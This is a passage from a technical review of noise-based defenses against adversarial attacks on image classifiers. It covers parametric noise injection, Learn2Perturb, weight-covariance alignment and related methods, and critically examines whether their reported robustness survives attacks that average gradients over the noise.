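By default, Rakin and colleagues put the noise on the weights and use one coefficient per layer. A 20-layer network therefore has only 20 extra parameters, and it predicts from a single noise draw. Backpropagation treats the drawn noise as a constant, which gives the gradient for the coefficient as

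$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\,\eta_i.$$

The sum is negative when the noise in this draw happened to point in a direction that lowers the loss, and gradient descent then raises $\alpha$. Over many draws, a standard identity for normal variables, $\mathbb{E}[\eta\, g(\eta)] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g'(\eta)]$, turns the average into

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\Big] = \alpha\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Tr}(H)\big],$$

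where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noisy weights. A network that fits its training images well sits near a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upward and the trace is positive. Gradient descent then moves $\alpha$ toward zero. In an experiment with ordinary training, all 20 coefficients fell from 0.25 to below 0.01, and the network kept 0% accuracy under PGD. Rakin and colleagues also exempt the coefficients from weight decay, the usual pull of all parameters toward zero, because it would shrink them further.

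Adversarial training works against this pull. Rakin and colleagues minimize an equal mixture of the loss on a clean image $x$ and on its adversarial version $x'$,

$$L' = \tfrac12\, L(f(x,\omega), y) + \tfrac12\, L(f(x',\omega), y),$$

and they generate $x'$ by running PGD on the noisy network. The attack aims at the network's own prediction for the clean image instead of the true label, a precaution against perturbations that give the label away.

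The coefficients probably now stay above zero because PGD fits $x'$ closely to the weights used during the attack. Fresh noise partly spoils that fit, so more noise can lower the loss on adversarial images. In the CVPR version of *Parametric Noise Injection*, He, Rakin and Fan (2019) describe the outcome as an equilibrium between too much noise, which hurts accuracy on every image, and too little, which has no regularizing effect.

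If this is why the coefficients do not shrink to zero, training does not distinguish noise that makes the network harder to fool from noise that only disrupts the attack used in training, which is PGD with one noise draw per step.

### Which layers kept their noise

Rakin and colleagues list the final coefficients for ResNet-20, the same small architecture on which Dhillon and colleagues tested activation pruning.

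| Layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training through the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.771 |
| 6 to 20 | at most 0.009 | at most 0.033 |

The noise remained mainly in the first quarter of the network, and most of it was in layer 5, where its standard deviation was 77% of that of the weights. In 12 of the last 15 layers, this ratio was below 1%.

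The coefficients depend on whether the adversarial images are generated with the noise. When Rakin and colleagues left the noise out of the attack but kept it in the weight updates, the coefficient of layer 5 grew to 5.856, probably because the gradients exploded. Accuracy fell to 71.0% on clean images and 18.1% under PGD.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The main tests use PGD with 7 steps and a budget of 8/255. With adversarial training alone, ResNet-20 had 83.8% clean accuracy, 39.1% under PGD and 46.6% under FGSM. Adding weight noise raised these to 84.9%, 45.9% and 54.5%.

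Noise in other places helped less. Rakin and colleagues tried it on the input image, on the inputs of each layer, on the outputs of each layer, and on weights and activations together. These alternatives all reached between 43.2% and 43.9% accuracy under PGD. They suggest that weight noise does better because it disturbs each connection separately, while activation noise disturbs whole units, but say they do not fully understand the difference.

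Finer control over the noise raised accuracy under PGD further. On their code page, *CVPR 2019 PNI*, He, Rakin and Fan (2019) report 48.4% accuracy under PGD with a separate noise coefficient for each channel (a group of weights that produces one feature map). With a coefficient for each weight, accuracy under PGD was 49.1% and clean accuracy fell to 80.7%.

The gain also varies with network size. The table gives accuracy under 7-step PGD for deeper networks and for versions of ResNet-20 with more channels per layer. The last column gives the accuracy of the networks in the third column when their noise is switched off during both the attack and the prediction.

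| Network | Adversarial training alone | With weight noise | Same network, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, 4 times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

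He and colleagues remark that the improvement becomes less significant as capacity grows. This is true for width, where the gain falls from 6.8 points to 3.0, but the gain shows no trend with depth, at 1.4 points on ResNet-32 and 7.7 on ResNet-44. Such large differences between similar networks suggest that chance variation between training runs can change the result by a few points. The published standard deviations, mostly 0.1 to 0.4 points over five trials, do not seem to include this variation. They probably come from repeating the attack on one trained network, since the noise-free baselines vary by at most 0.1 points.

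The benefit was smaller against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attack needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.12 to fool an undefended network. On the ResNet-20 with four times the width, the average was 1.97 with or without noise, and on ResNet-18, a much larger network, noise raised it from 2.39 to 2.63. The attack ran only 10 gradient iterations for each value of $c$ and did not average over the noise, so even the small gain on ResNet-18 may come from the attack's weakness rather than from added robustness.

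### Two explanations for the drop without noise

The most informative results in the original paper are those with the noise turned off, which gives PGD exact gradients. The noise-trained ResNet-20's accuracy under attack then fell to about 31.5%, which is 14.5 points below its own result with noise and 7.6 points below plain adversarial training. The noise-trained weights were less robust than ordinary adversarially trained ones in six of the seven networks, and 1.5 points more robust in ResNet-56.

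Rakin and colleagues ask whether this means that the randomness only reduces the strength of the attack, and they answer no. The drop fits two explanations:

- **The noise protects the network.** Training fitted the weights to work with noise, and the expected output over the noise may be harder to fool than the output of the noiseless network. Switching the noise off then removes a working part of the defense.
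- **The noise weakens the attack.** PGD met noisy gradients during training and so produced weaker adversarial images, which taught the weights less. At test time the same noise hides the shortfall, because the attack that measures robustness has the same handicap.

Among the noise locations compared, weight noise gave the highest accuracy with the noise on (45.9%) and the lowest with it off (31.5%), while input noise gave the lowest with it on (43.3%) and the highest with it off (34.9%). The second explanation predicts this pattern, but a network that relies heavily on its noise would show it too, so the comparison doesn't decide between the two explanations.

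An attack that averages the gradient over many noise draws would show whether the noise protects the network or weakens the attack. Accuracy should stay near 45.9% however many draws are averaged if the noise protects the network, and fall below the 39.1% of adversarial training alone if it weakens the attack. A test that needs less computation is to generate adversarial images with the noise off and classify them with the noise on, the approach that broke activation pruning. The original results include neither test.

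### The case that the gradients are sound

Rakin and colleagues rely mostly on the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and report that their defense shows none of them.

| Warning sign | Evidence that it is absent | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One step beats many | FGSM left 54.5% accuracy and PGD left 45.9% | PGD takes seven fresh draws and FGSM takes one, so noise handicaps FGSM more |
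| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Images made on another network left about 75% | Such images are weak against adversarially trained networks in general |
| Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% | Accuracy reached 0% as the budget grew | With no limit on the change, even a poor gradient estimate is enough |
| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | None: they argue that the check applies only if gradient attacks fail, and theirs succeed at larger budgets | A brute-force search at 8/255 would still be informative |
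| A larger budget does not help | Accuracy fell as the budget grew | A noisy gradient also gains from a larger budget |

All five signs indicate that an attack has failed badly. An attack whose gradient estimate is noisy but right slightly more often than wrong will show none of them, because it still improves with more steps and larger budgets. The dispute here is over 3 to 7 percentage points, and an attack can fall that far short without showing any of the signs.

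Their other main argument is that if the defense worked only because a single draw gives a bad gradient, more attack steps should eventually break it. Accuracy on ResNet-18 stopped falling at about 40 steps and was still above the baseline at 100.

This reasoning leaves out the projection, which cuts off any movement beyond the edge of the permitted range. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* repeated this setup with a step size of 0.01, which lets a pixel value cross its whole range of ±0.031 in about seven steps. Because of the projection, the value's position depends mostly on the last few dozen steps. If the earlier pixel value, whose gradient has the right sign on 54% of single draws, follows a random walk with these odds, its chance of being on the right side of its starting point levels off at about 65%. On average it gets about a fifth of the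 way to the edge where an exact gradient would put it. More steps of the same size do not improve this. With 25 draws per step, it ends up on the right side 96% of the time and gets three quarters of the way.

PGD with one draw per step would therefore plateau at 40 steps against a noisy gradient. It also plateaus there against an ordinary adversarially trained network, so the plateau does not distinguish the two cases. If the longer attacks also used smaller steps, they would have averaged out more of the noise, but still less than they would have with several draws per step.

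*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) supports the point about draws with attacks on a related type of classifier, CIFAR-10 networks that average their predictions over Gaussian noise on the image. With one draw per step, the attack was weaker than plain PGD on the noise-free network. It became stronger with more draws, but did not improve noticeably beyond 128.

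Rakin and colleagues used a transfer experiment to try to show that noise does not weaken PGD. They trained one ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and another with weight noise, then attacked each with adversarial images generated on the other. The noisy network's accuracy was 75.1%, and the plain network's was 75.2%. They conclude that the noise barely affects the strength of the attack.

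Equal numbers in the two directions don't establish that, because the targets differ. Noise might weaken the images made from the noisy network, but that network might also be an easier target, and the two effects could cancel. The experiment lacks a control in which the source is a second adversarially trained network without noise. Accuracy of about 75% also means that most of these images fail against any target, so a difference would be hard to detect.

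ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes in the network's output scores, succeeded on almost 80% of 200 test images against plain adversarial training. Its success rate was 69.6% with noise on the layer outputs alone, 57.7% with noise on the weights alone, and 50.0% with both. Noise disrupts gradient-free attacks like this one, so a lower success rate is expected even if the network is no harder to fool.

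In the conference version, He and colleagues argue explicitly that a defense that mainly regularizes the network should raise accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy, as theirs does. But weakening the attack used in training has the same effect on clean accuracy. Ordinary training, the extreme case, gave ResNet-20 92.1% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD. A network trained on weaker adversarial images should fall between ordinary and adversarial training, with higher clean accuracy and lower true robustness than a network trained on stronger ones. With the noise off, all seven networks in the table above had higher clean accuracy than their plain adversarially trained counterparts, and six of the seven had lower accuracy under PGD.

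The conference version criticizes activation pruning and noise layers on the grounds that their gains come mainly from stochastic gradients. It does not add an attack with averaged gradients, although both versions cite the paper by Athalye and colleagues that used one on random networks.

### Tests with averaged gradients

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, ran the missing attack on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 100 randomly chosen classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on all 1,000. They adversarially trained every network, with and without the noise, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The attack was PGD with 10 steps and 5 random restarts, first with one noise draw per step and then with an average over 25 draws for the ResNet and 5 for the transformer. The table shows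 the default version of the defense, with weight noise and one coefficient per layer.

| Network and budget | Adversarial training alone | With noise, one draw | With noise, averaged | Margin after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% | −2.7 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% | −6.4 |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% | −1.7 |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% | −1.3 |

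With one draw per step, the noise seems to add 2.5 to 9.7 points of accuracy, but averaging turns each of these gains into a loss. On the ResNet at 4/255, averaging lowered accuracy by 16 points, far more than the defense's apparent gain. The result also holds for channel-wise and weight-by-weight coefficients, and on the ResNet for noise on the layer outputs. All 16 noisy networks that Popovic and colleagues tested had higher clean accuracy than their baselines and lower accuracy under averaged PGD. This combination would be expected if noise had weakened the adversarial images used in training, so it strongly supports the second explanation of the noise-off results.

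The number of attack steps also mattered. Averaged FGSM, which takes a single step, left all six noisy transformers slightly ahead of their baselines, so an evaluation that averaged over the noise but took only one step would have confirmed the gain.

Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers, including the one on parametric noise injection, that used the five warning signs of obfuscation to argue that a defense's robustness was genuine. A defense can show none of these signs and still owe its gain to obfuscation, so they recommend adding an averaged-gradient attack to the test, though they warn that even this may miss some cases. They took the result that none of the signs appeared from the original CIFAR-10 experiments and did not repeat all five checks on ImageNet, but their claim that passing the checks is insufficient depends little on this.

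Two features of the setup limit how far the result generalizes. The adversarial training took less computation than the kind Rakin and colleagues used, probably with a single attack step, since the step sizes of 2.5/255 and 5/255 are larger than the budgets. The restarts may also put random networks at a disadvantage. If an image counts as broken when any of five attempts succeeds, a noisy network has five chances to misclassify it by chance, which could account for part of the negative margins. The restarts cannot explain why averaging lowered accuracy, because the one-draw attack also had five.

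The evidence on CIFAR-10 is more favorable. *Learn2Perturb* (Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a rival noise defense, reports that parametric noise injection kept 48.65% accuracy against PGD averaged over 80 noise draws per step. The paper does not name the network tested, but only the two largest networks it reports exceeded that figure under plain PGD. These were a ResNet-20 with four times the width (49.1%) and a ResNet-18 (49.4%), so averaging seems to have lowered accuracy by less than one point. Adversarial training alone reached 46.1% on the wide ResNet-20 and 43.9% on the ResNet-18, so parametric noise injection would still be 2.5 to 4.8 points ahead.

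That margin was measured with a short attack, since Jeddi and colleagues report 7 PGD steps and mention no restarts. With 80 draws per step, the gradients should be fairly accurate, so the small number of steps is a more likely source of error than the noise. The adversarial training baseline was tested with the same 7 steps, so the comparison looks fair, but a longer attack might reduce the two networks' accuracy by different amounts.

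The amount of noise may explain some of the disagreement with the ImageNet results. Jeddi and colleagues observe that the noise coefficients tend to shrink toward zero during training, even with adversarial training. A network with little noise left has nearly deterministic gradients, so averaging them makes little difference. This cannot fully explain the result for the wide ResNet-20, which lost 5.3 points when Rakin and colleagues switched its noise off. If the averaged attack on CIFAR-10 was adequate, noise gave some real protection there, and the first explanation is partly right for larger networks.

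*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* retrained the defense on ResNet-20 for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN and attacked it with averaged gradients. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the defense matched adversarial training at most perturbation sizes and was slightly better only at large ones. This result is weaker than the original PGD figures suggest, although the attack uses $\ell_2$ perturbations and both defenses were trained on $\ell_\infty$ ones.

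Jeddi and colleagues also ran a Carlini-Wagner attack at several confidence levels. At confidence 0, the noisy network kept 66.9% accuracy, while a network with adversarial training alone kept none. The noisy network's accuracy fell to 34.0% at confidence 1 and 0.8% at confidence 5. Zhou and colleagues' randomly perturbed weights also failed at higher confidence.

A longer attack on the CIFAR-10 networks would show how much of the remaining margin is real. With 100 steps and 80 noise draws per step, it needs 8,000 backward passes per image, compared with 100 if the gradients come from the network with its noise off. The attack can also average the loss over random noise added to the image, as *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) does.

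## Learn2Perturb, weight-covariance alignment and later noise designs

Training tends to shrink the noise that parametric noise injection adds. In 2020, Jeddi and colleagues responded with Learn2Perturb, which gives every feature its own noise level and adds a term to the loss that pushes the levels up. Weight-covariance alignment, introduced a year later, matches the direction of the noise to the weights of the last layer. It had a reported 71.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, but that figure is doubtful because a gradient-free attack in the same paper left only 49.0%. Later designs drop parts of factorized weights, draw filters at random, or train on a GPU that runs at too low a voltage. When researchers averaged gradients over the noise, Learn2Perturb kept most of its gain, but a defense for vision transformers lost all of its gain.

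### A term that keeps the noise up

Learn2Perturb adds noise to the output of each residual block, just before the ReLU. Every value $h_j$ in that output has its own noise level $\theta_j$:

$$\tilde h_j = h_j + \theta_j\, n_j, \qquad n_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The default version of parametric noise injection learns one coefficient per layer, while Learn2Perturb learns a noise level for each value that a block outputs. An early block of ResNet-20 outputs 16 maps of 32 by 32 values, so Learn2Perturb learns 16,384 noise levels for that block.

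The classification loss would drive these levels toward zero, so Jeddi and colleagues subtract a term that rewards noise:

$$\min_{W,\theta}\ L(W,\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{\tau}\sum_j \sqrt{\theta_j}.$$

Here $W$ denotes the weights and $\gamma = 10^{-4}$ sets the strength of the term. The upward push on a noise level is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta_j}$, so it is five times as strong at 0.01 as at 0.25. The divisor $\tau$ is the harmonic sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which gains one term per epoch and reaches about 6.4 after the 330 epochs of training with noise. The push therefore weakens slowly, which gives the weights time to settle.

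Training alternates between the weights and the noise levels, holding one fixed while updating the other. Adversarial training updates the weights. The noise levels change according to both the gradient of the classification loss and the upward push.

Jeddi and colleagues also tried a version in which only the push changes the noise levels. If all levels start equal, they stay equal and grow on a schedule. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under 7-step PGD at 8/255, with one noise draw per step.

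| Network | Adversarial training alone | Parametric noise injection | Noise on a schedule | Full Learn2Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.3% | 56.1% |

Learning the individual levels adds only 0.9 to 2.7 points over the schedule, but also recovers about 2.5 points of clean accuracy. Most of the gain over parametric noise injection seems to come from having more noise, regardless of where it is placed. With the full method, clean accuracy was within 0.2 points of that of adversarial training alone on two of the networks and 1.7 points lower on ResNet-56.

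Learn2Perturb, unlike parametric noise injection, does not scale the noise to the values it disturbs. Training could therefore make the noise negligible by enlarging the network's features, even while every noise level rises. Weight decay discourages this only mildly.

### Learn2Perturb with averaged gradients

Jeddi and colleagues repeated PGD with gradients averaged over 80 noise draws per step, and Learn2Perturb kept 53.34% accuracy. They do not say which network they tested. If it was ResNet-18, averaging lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and left the defense 9.4 points ahead of adversarial training alone. If it was the ResNet-20 with four times the width, averaging lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and left a 7.2-point lead. Parametric noise injection kept 48.65% in the same test. Learn2Perturb therefore gained more over adversarial training but also lost more to averaging, as expected of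 a network with more noise.

The attack used only seven steps, and the published tables are unreliable. One table lists 54.62% ± 0.06 six times, for three networks under both Learn2Perturb and a rival defense. At least some of these entries must be copying errors, and the ResNet-56 result appears elsewhere in the paper as 54.84%.

Transfer experiments in the supplement suggest that the noise weakens the attack to some degree. On ResNet-20, Learn2Perturb kept 56.8% accuracy on adversarial images made on a plain adversarially trained network, while the plain network kept 67.3% on images made on Learn2Perturb. On ResNet-18 the accuracies were 65.6% and 70.4%. The plain network is easier to attack directly, so the images made on Learn2Perturb were probably weak. However, images transferred from the plain network reduced Learn2Perturb's accuracy less than direct PGD did, so this transfer attack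 does not break the defense.

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy fell from 83.6% at confidence 0 to 34.8% at confidence 5, the highest setting tested, and had not leveled off. Accuracy with parametric noise injection fell faster, reaching 0.8% at confidence 5.

### Noise aligned with the last layer

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, put all the noise in the last hidden layer. The network first reduces an image $x$ to a short list of features $f(x)$, 32 numbers in the ten-class tests. It then adds noise $z$ and applies a linear layer to get the logits:

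$$h(x) = W\big(f(x)+z\big) + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma).$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ sets how strong the noise is on each feature and how it is correlated across features. Earlier defenses drew the noise for each feature independently, which makes $\Sigma$ diagonal. Eustratiadis and colleagues allow correlated noise by multiplying 32 independent standard normal values by a triangular matrix $L$, trained along with the weights, so that $\Sigma = LL^\top$.

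A bound for two classes motivates the design. Let $w$ be the weight vector of the last layer, $m$ the margin by which the noiseless network gets an image right, and $s = \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$ the standard deviation that the noise adds to the score. The noisy network errs with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$. An attack that lowers the noiseless margin by at most $\Delta$ raises this to at most $\Phi((\Delta-m)/s)$. Since $\Phi$ never climbs faster than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.4,

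$$\text{rise in error} \ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi}\; s}.$$

More noise in the direction of $w$ makes the bound smaller. For a given amount of noise, $s$ is largest when $w$ points in the direction where the noise is strongest. With independent noise, that direction is one of the feature axes, so the weight vectors would have to lie close to the axes, which restricts where the network can place its decision boundaries. Correlated noise avoids this restriction because it can be strongest in any direction.

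Training therefore minimizes

$$L_{\text{class}} - \sum_{i}\ln\big(w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i\big) + \lambda\sum_i\|w_i\|_2^2,$$

with one weight vector $w_i$ per class. The alignment term depends only on the weights and the covariance, so it needs no adversarial images, and training costs little more than it does for an undefended network. The last term stops the network from satisfying the second by inflating its weights, and a similar penalty applies to the covariance.

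### What the bound leaves open

Suppose the margin is 2 and the attack can lower it by 3. With $s = 1$, the error rate is 2.3% on clean images and 84% under attack, and the bound on the gap exceeds 100 points. With $s = 5$, the error rate is 34% on clean images and 58% under attack. The gap shrinks from 82 points to 23, close to the bound of 24, but much of that reduction comes from the higher error rate on clean images.

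The classification loss works against this by forcing the network to keep its margins large compared with the noise. The network can do so by separating the classes better, which could make it more robust. It can also multiply all its features by ten, which multiplies $m$ and $\Delta$ by ten and leaves the network as easy to fool as before. The objective penalizes the last layer and the covariance but does not limit $\Delta$. Eustratiadis and colleagues checked the bound on linear classifiers that separate handwritten zeros from ones, where they could calculate $\Delta$ exactly. The theory does not provide $\Delta$ for deep networks, although it is the quantity that matters most there.

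By the same calculation, an attacker can switch the noise off and compute exact gradients. Noise enters only before a linear layer, so the logits are the noiseless logits plus Gaussian noise that does not depend on the image. With two classes, the image that most reduces the noiseless margin therefore also most raises the noisy network's error rate.

It also limits how much the noise can add. If an altered image fools the noiseless network, some wrong class has a higher noiseless logit than the correct one, and the correct class overtakes it on fewer than half of all draws. The noisy network can therefore score 71.4% under attack only if its noiseless weights classify at least 43% of the same altered images correctly. That robustness would have to come from clean training with noise alone. Running PGD on the noiseless network would test this directly, but Eustratiadis and colleagues do not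 report that attack.

### Two attacks that disagree

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, weight-covariance alignment reached 93.2% clean accuracy, almost the same as the undefended network. Under 10 steps of PGD at 8/255, with gradients averaged over 50 draws per step, its accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 55.9% for independent noise and 3.9% without a defense. With a single draw per step, accuracy was 75.1%, and the attack stopped improving at about 40 draws. Adding adversarial training gave about 70.5% accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by three to five points. When the defender averaged the logits over 10 draws, accuracy under attack fell to 68.8%.

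The paper's two stronger attacks, PGD with 100 random restarts and Square Attack, raise doubts about the 71.4%. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help.

| Budget (pixel levels) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, PGD | 45.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Defended, PGD | 73.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 28.2% | 10.5% |
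| Defended, Square Attack | 51.7% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 36.9% | 28.6% |

At 8 levels, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered accuracy by 22 points more than a gradient-based attack did. Noise usually weakens gradient-free attacks, so this result is more telling than it would be on an ordinary network. Part of the gap could be luck, since Square Attack queries the network many times and a noisy network sometimes errs by chance. But PGD with 100 restarts also queried the network many times, and the restarts lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

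The PGD row is odd even on its own. A change of one level lowers accuracy by 20 points, but a budget sixteen times as large lowers it by only 3.5 more. At 128 levels, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, which would reduce any ten-class classifier to about 10% accuracy. Square Attack leaves accuracy at 28.6% with that budget, so it too is far from the best possible attack.

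One possible cause is that the network is too confident for PGD to work. PGD uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. If the correct logit leads by more than about 17, single-precision arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero. Averaging over 50 draws does not help, because the gradient is zero on every draw. Such leads are possible because nothing in the objective keeps the features small. Attacking the logit margin instead of the cross-entropy would test this explanation. A later attack on this defense instead smooths the loss over small changes to the image.

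PGD's settings are also weak. Each of the 10 steps moves a pixel value by a tenth of the budget, so a value that starts at the original image reaches the edge of its allowed range only if the gradient has the same sign at every step.

Eustratiadis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the defense shows none of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. To compare black-box with white-box attacks, they cite an attack that alters only one to five pixels and is weaker than PGD, and do not mention their Square Attack result. To test random search, they sampled 1,000 points around each of 100 images that FGSM had already broken, and 98% of the images survived. This check should have used images on which gradient attacks fail, and it used a hundredth of the recommended number of samples. The remaining three checks give the expected results, although PGD's success barely rises as the perturbation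 grows from 1 to 16 levels.

### Dropout inside factorized weights

Dropout leaves holes in a layer's activations, and heavy dropout costs clean accuracy. Bulat, Kossaifi and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive Tensorization*, tried to avoid this by hiding the randomness one level deeper. They store the weights of each convolution as a core tensor $\mathcal{G}$ and four factor matrices $U$, one for each dimension of the weights (filters, input channels, height and width). Multiplying them together restores the full weights. On every pass, the network drops random slices of the core along each dimension:

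$$\tilde{\mathcal{W}} = \big(\mathcal{G}\times_0 M_F \times_1 M_C \times_2 M_H \times_3 M_W\big)\times_0 U^F \times_1 U^C \times_2 U^H \times_3 U^W.$$

The matrices $M$ are diagonal, and each diagonal entry is one with probability $\theta$ and zero otherwise. An entry of the core is kept only if all four of its slices are kept, which happens with probability $\theta^4$, or 81% for $\theta = 0.95$ and 41% for $\theta = 0.8$. The dropped entries don't leave zeros in the restored weights, because every weight mixes many entries of the core.

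Without adversarial training, a ResNet-18 with $\theta = 0.8$ kept 42.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10 steps of PGD at 8/255, with one draw per step, compared with 44% for plain adversarial training. AutoAttack lowered the tensorized network's accuracy to 37.5%, and Bulat and colleagues acknowledge that it is noticeably less robust under this attack. With $\theta = 0.9$, accuracy under PGD was 28.1% at 8/255 and 27.4% at 16/255. Doubling the perturbation budget barely lowered accuracy, which is another warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

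Combined with adversarial training, the defense did much better, keeping 75.4% accuracy under the same PGD attack at $\theta = 0.95$, 31 points more than adversarial training alone. Bulat and colleagues then attacked their best model, presumably this one, with 500 steps and up to 20 draws per step. Accuracy fell to 54.9%, erasing about two thirds of the gain, with no significant further loss between 10 and 20 draws. The remaining 11 points are fairly good evidence of a real improvement, since the baseline faced a much shorter attack.

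Another of their tests is weaker evidence of robustness than they suggest. They generated adversarial images with the full weights and submitted them to the random network with $\theta = 0.9$. The network kept 74.1% accuracy at 8/255, which they present as robustness against an attacker who knows everything. But one-draw PGD through the random network had left about 28%. The full weights approximate the random network poorly, probably because it trained with a third of its core missing on each pass and never learned to work with all of it. An attacker could instead multiply the core by its average survival rate to approximate the mean of the random weights.

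### Random filters and limits on the noise

Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, replace some of a network's convolution filters with random ones. They present noise as a way to keep attackers from computing precise gradients, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) reports 63.02% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-18 with random filters in its first layer, compared with 62.49% for Dong and Xu's version. With 10,000 test images, this half-point difference is small enough to be due to chance.

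These filters resist the shortcut that broke activation pruning, which was to replace random values with their average. Their weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, so the shortcut would set them all to zero. An attacker has to average gradients over draws of the weights instead, and the main question is how many draws to use.

*Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (NeurIPS 2023) trains the mean and spread of the random weights but keeps them within limits. The upper limit keeps the noise from shifting the network's predictions too far, and the lower limit makes gradients from different draws point in different directions. *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness through Random Sampling under Constraints*, by Ma, Dong and Xu, derives a minimum total spread at which two draws of the weights are likely to be nearly perpendicular.

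Dissimilar gradients are what an attacker who averages expects to face, and one can calculate how much they slow the attack. Suppose the gradients from all draws have the same length and any two have cosine similarity $\rho$. The cosine between the average of $k$ gradients and the exact expected gradient is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

For $\rho = 0.1$, one draw gives 0.32, ten give 0.73 and a hundred give 0.96. For $\rho = 0.01$, they give 0.10, 0.30 and 0.71, and the attacker needs about a thousand draws to reach 0.95. A minimum noise level therefore increases the number of draws an attacker needs, but it doesn't make the averaged network harder to fool unless the noise also improves the weights during training.

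Evaluations of other recent designs have mostly added attack steps or restarts rather than more random draws per step. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* reports stable accuracy up to 1,000 PGD steps and 10 restarts. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, whose network starts each prediction from a random internal state, varies the steps from 10 to 100 but always uses 5 draws per step.

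Ma, Huang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Robustness via Deformable Convolution with Stochasticity* that defenses which add noise to the data depend heavily on the noise settings and always reduce accuracy on clean inputs. They instead put the randomness in deformable convolutions, which read their input at shifted positions.

### More noise in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2021) multiply each channel of the tokens by a random factor between $1-\Delta$ and $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the noise strength, and use the same factor for every token. They adversarially fine-tuned an ImageNet transformer, DeiT-S, at three noise strengths and attacked it with 10 steps of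 PGD and 5 restarts. The table shows results at a budget of 4/255, with predictions averaged over 50 draws.

| Noise strength $\Delta$ | Clean accuracy | PGD, one draw per step | PGD, 5 draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 65.0% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.1 | 65.3% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 31.5% | 26.6% |
| 1.0 | 70.5% | 36.4% | 24.9% |

More noise appears to make the network more robust when the attack uses one noise draw per step, but less robust when it uses five. With five draws, the network at full noise strength is 2.3 points less robust than the one without noise. Clean accuracy rises with the noise, as it does with parametric noise injection, but this experiment varies the noise strength and shows that the effect grows with it.

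Popovic and colleagues acknowledge that their noise is not significantly better than the deterministic baseline under the averaged attack. They add that the attack needs more computation, and that defenders could design noise to make the average harder to estimate. Both remarks count the attacker's extra work as part of the defense, an approach Athalye and colleagues rejected in 2018.

### Noise from an undervolted GPU

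A processor that receives too little voltage switches its transistors more slowly, so some results are not ready when the clock ticks. The resulting errors provide noise that does not have to be generated separately. Earlier studies introduced such faults into trained networks at prediction time, mostly by simulating them in software. *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) instead lowers the voltage of a real GPU during training and restores it for predictions.

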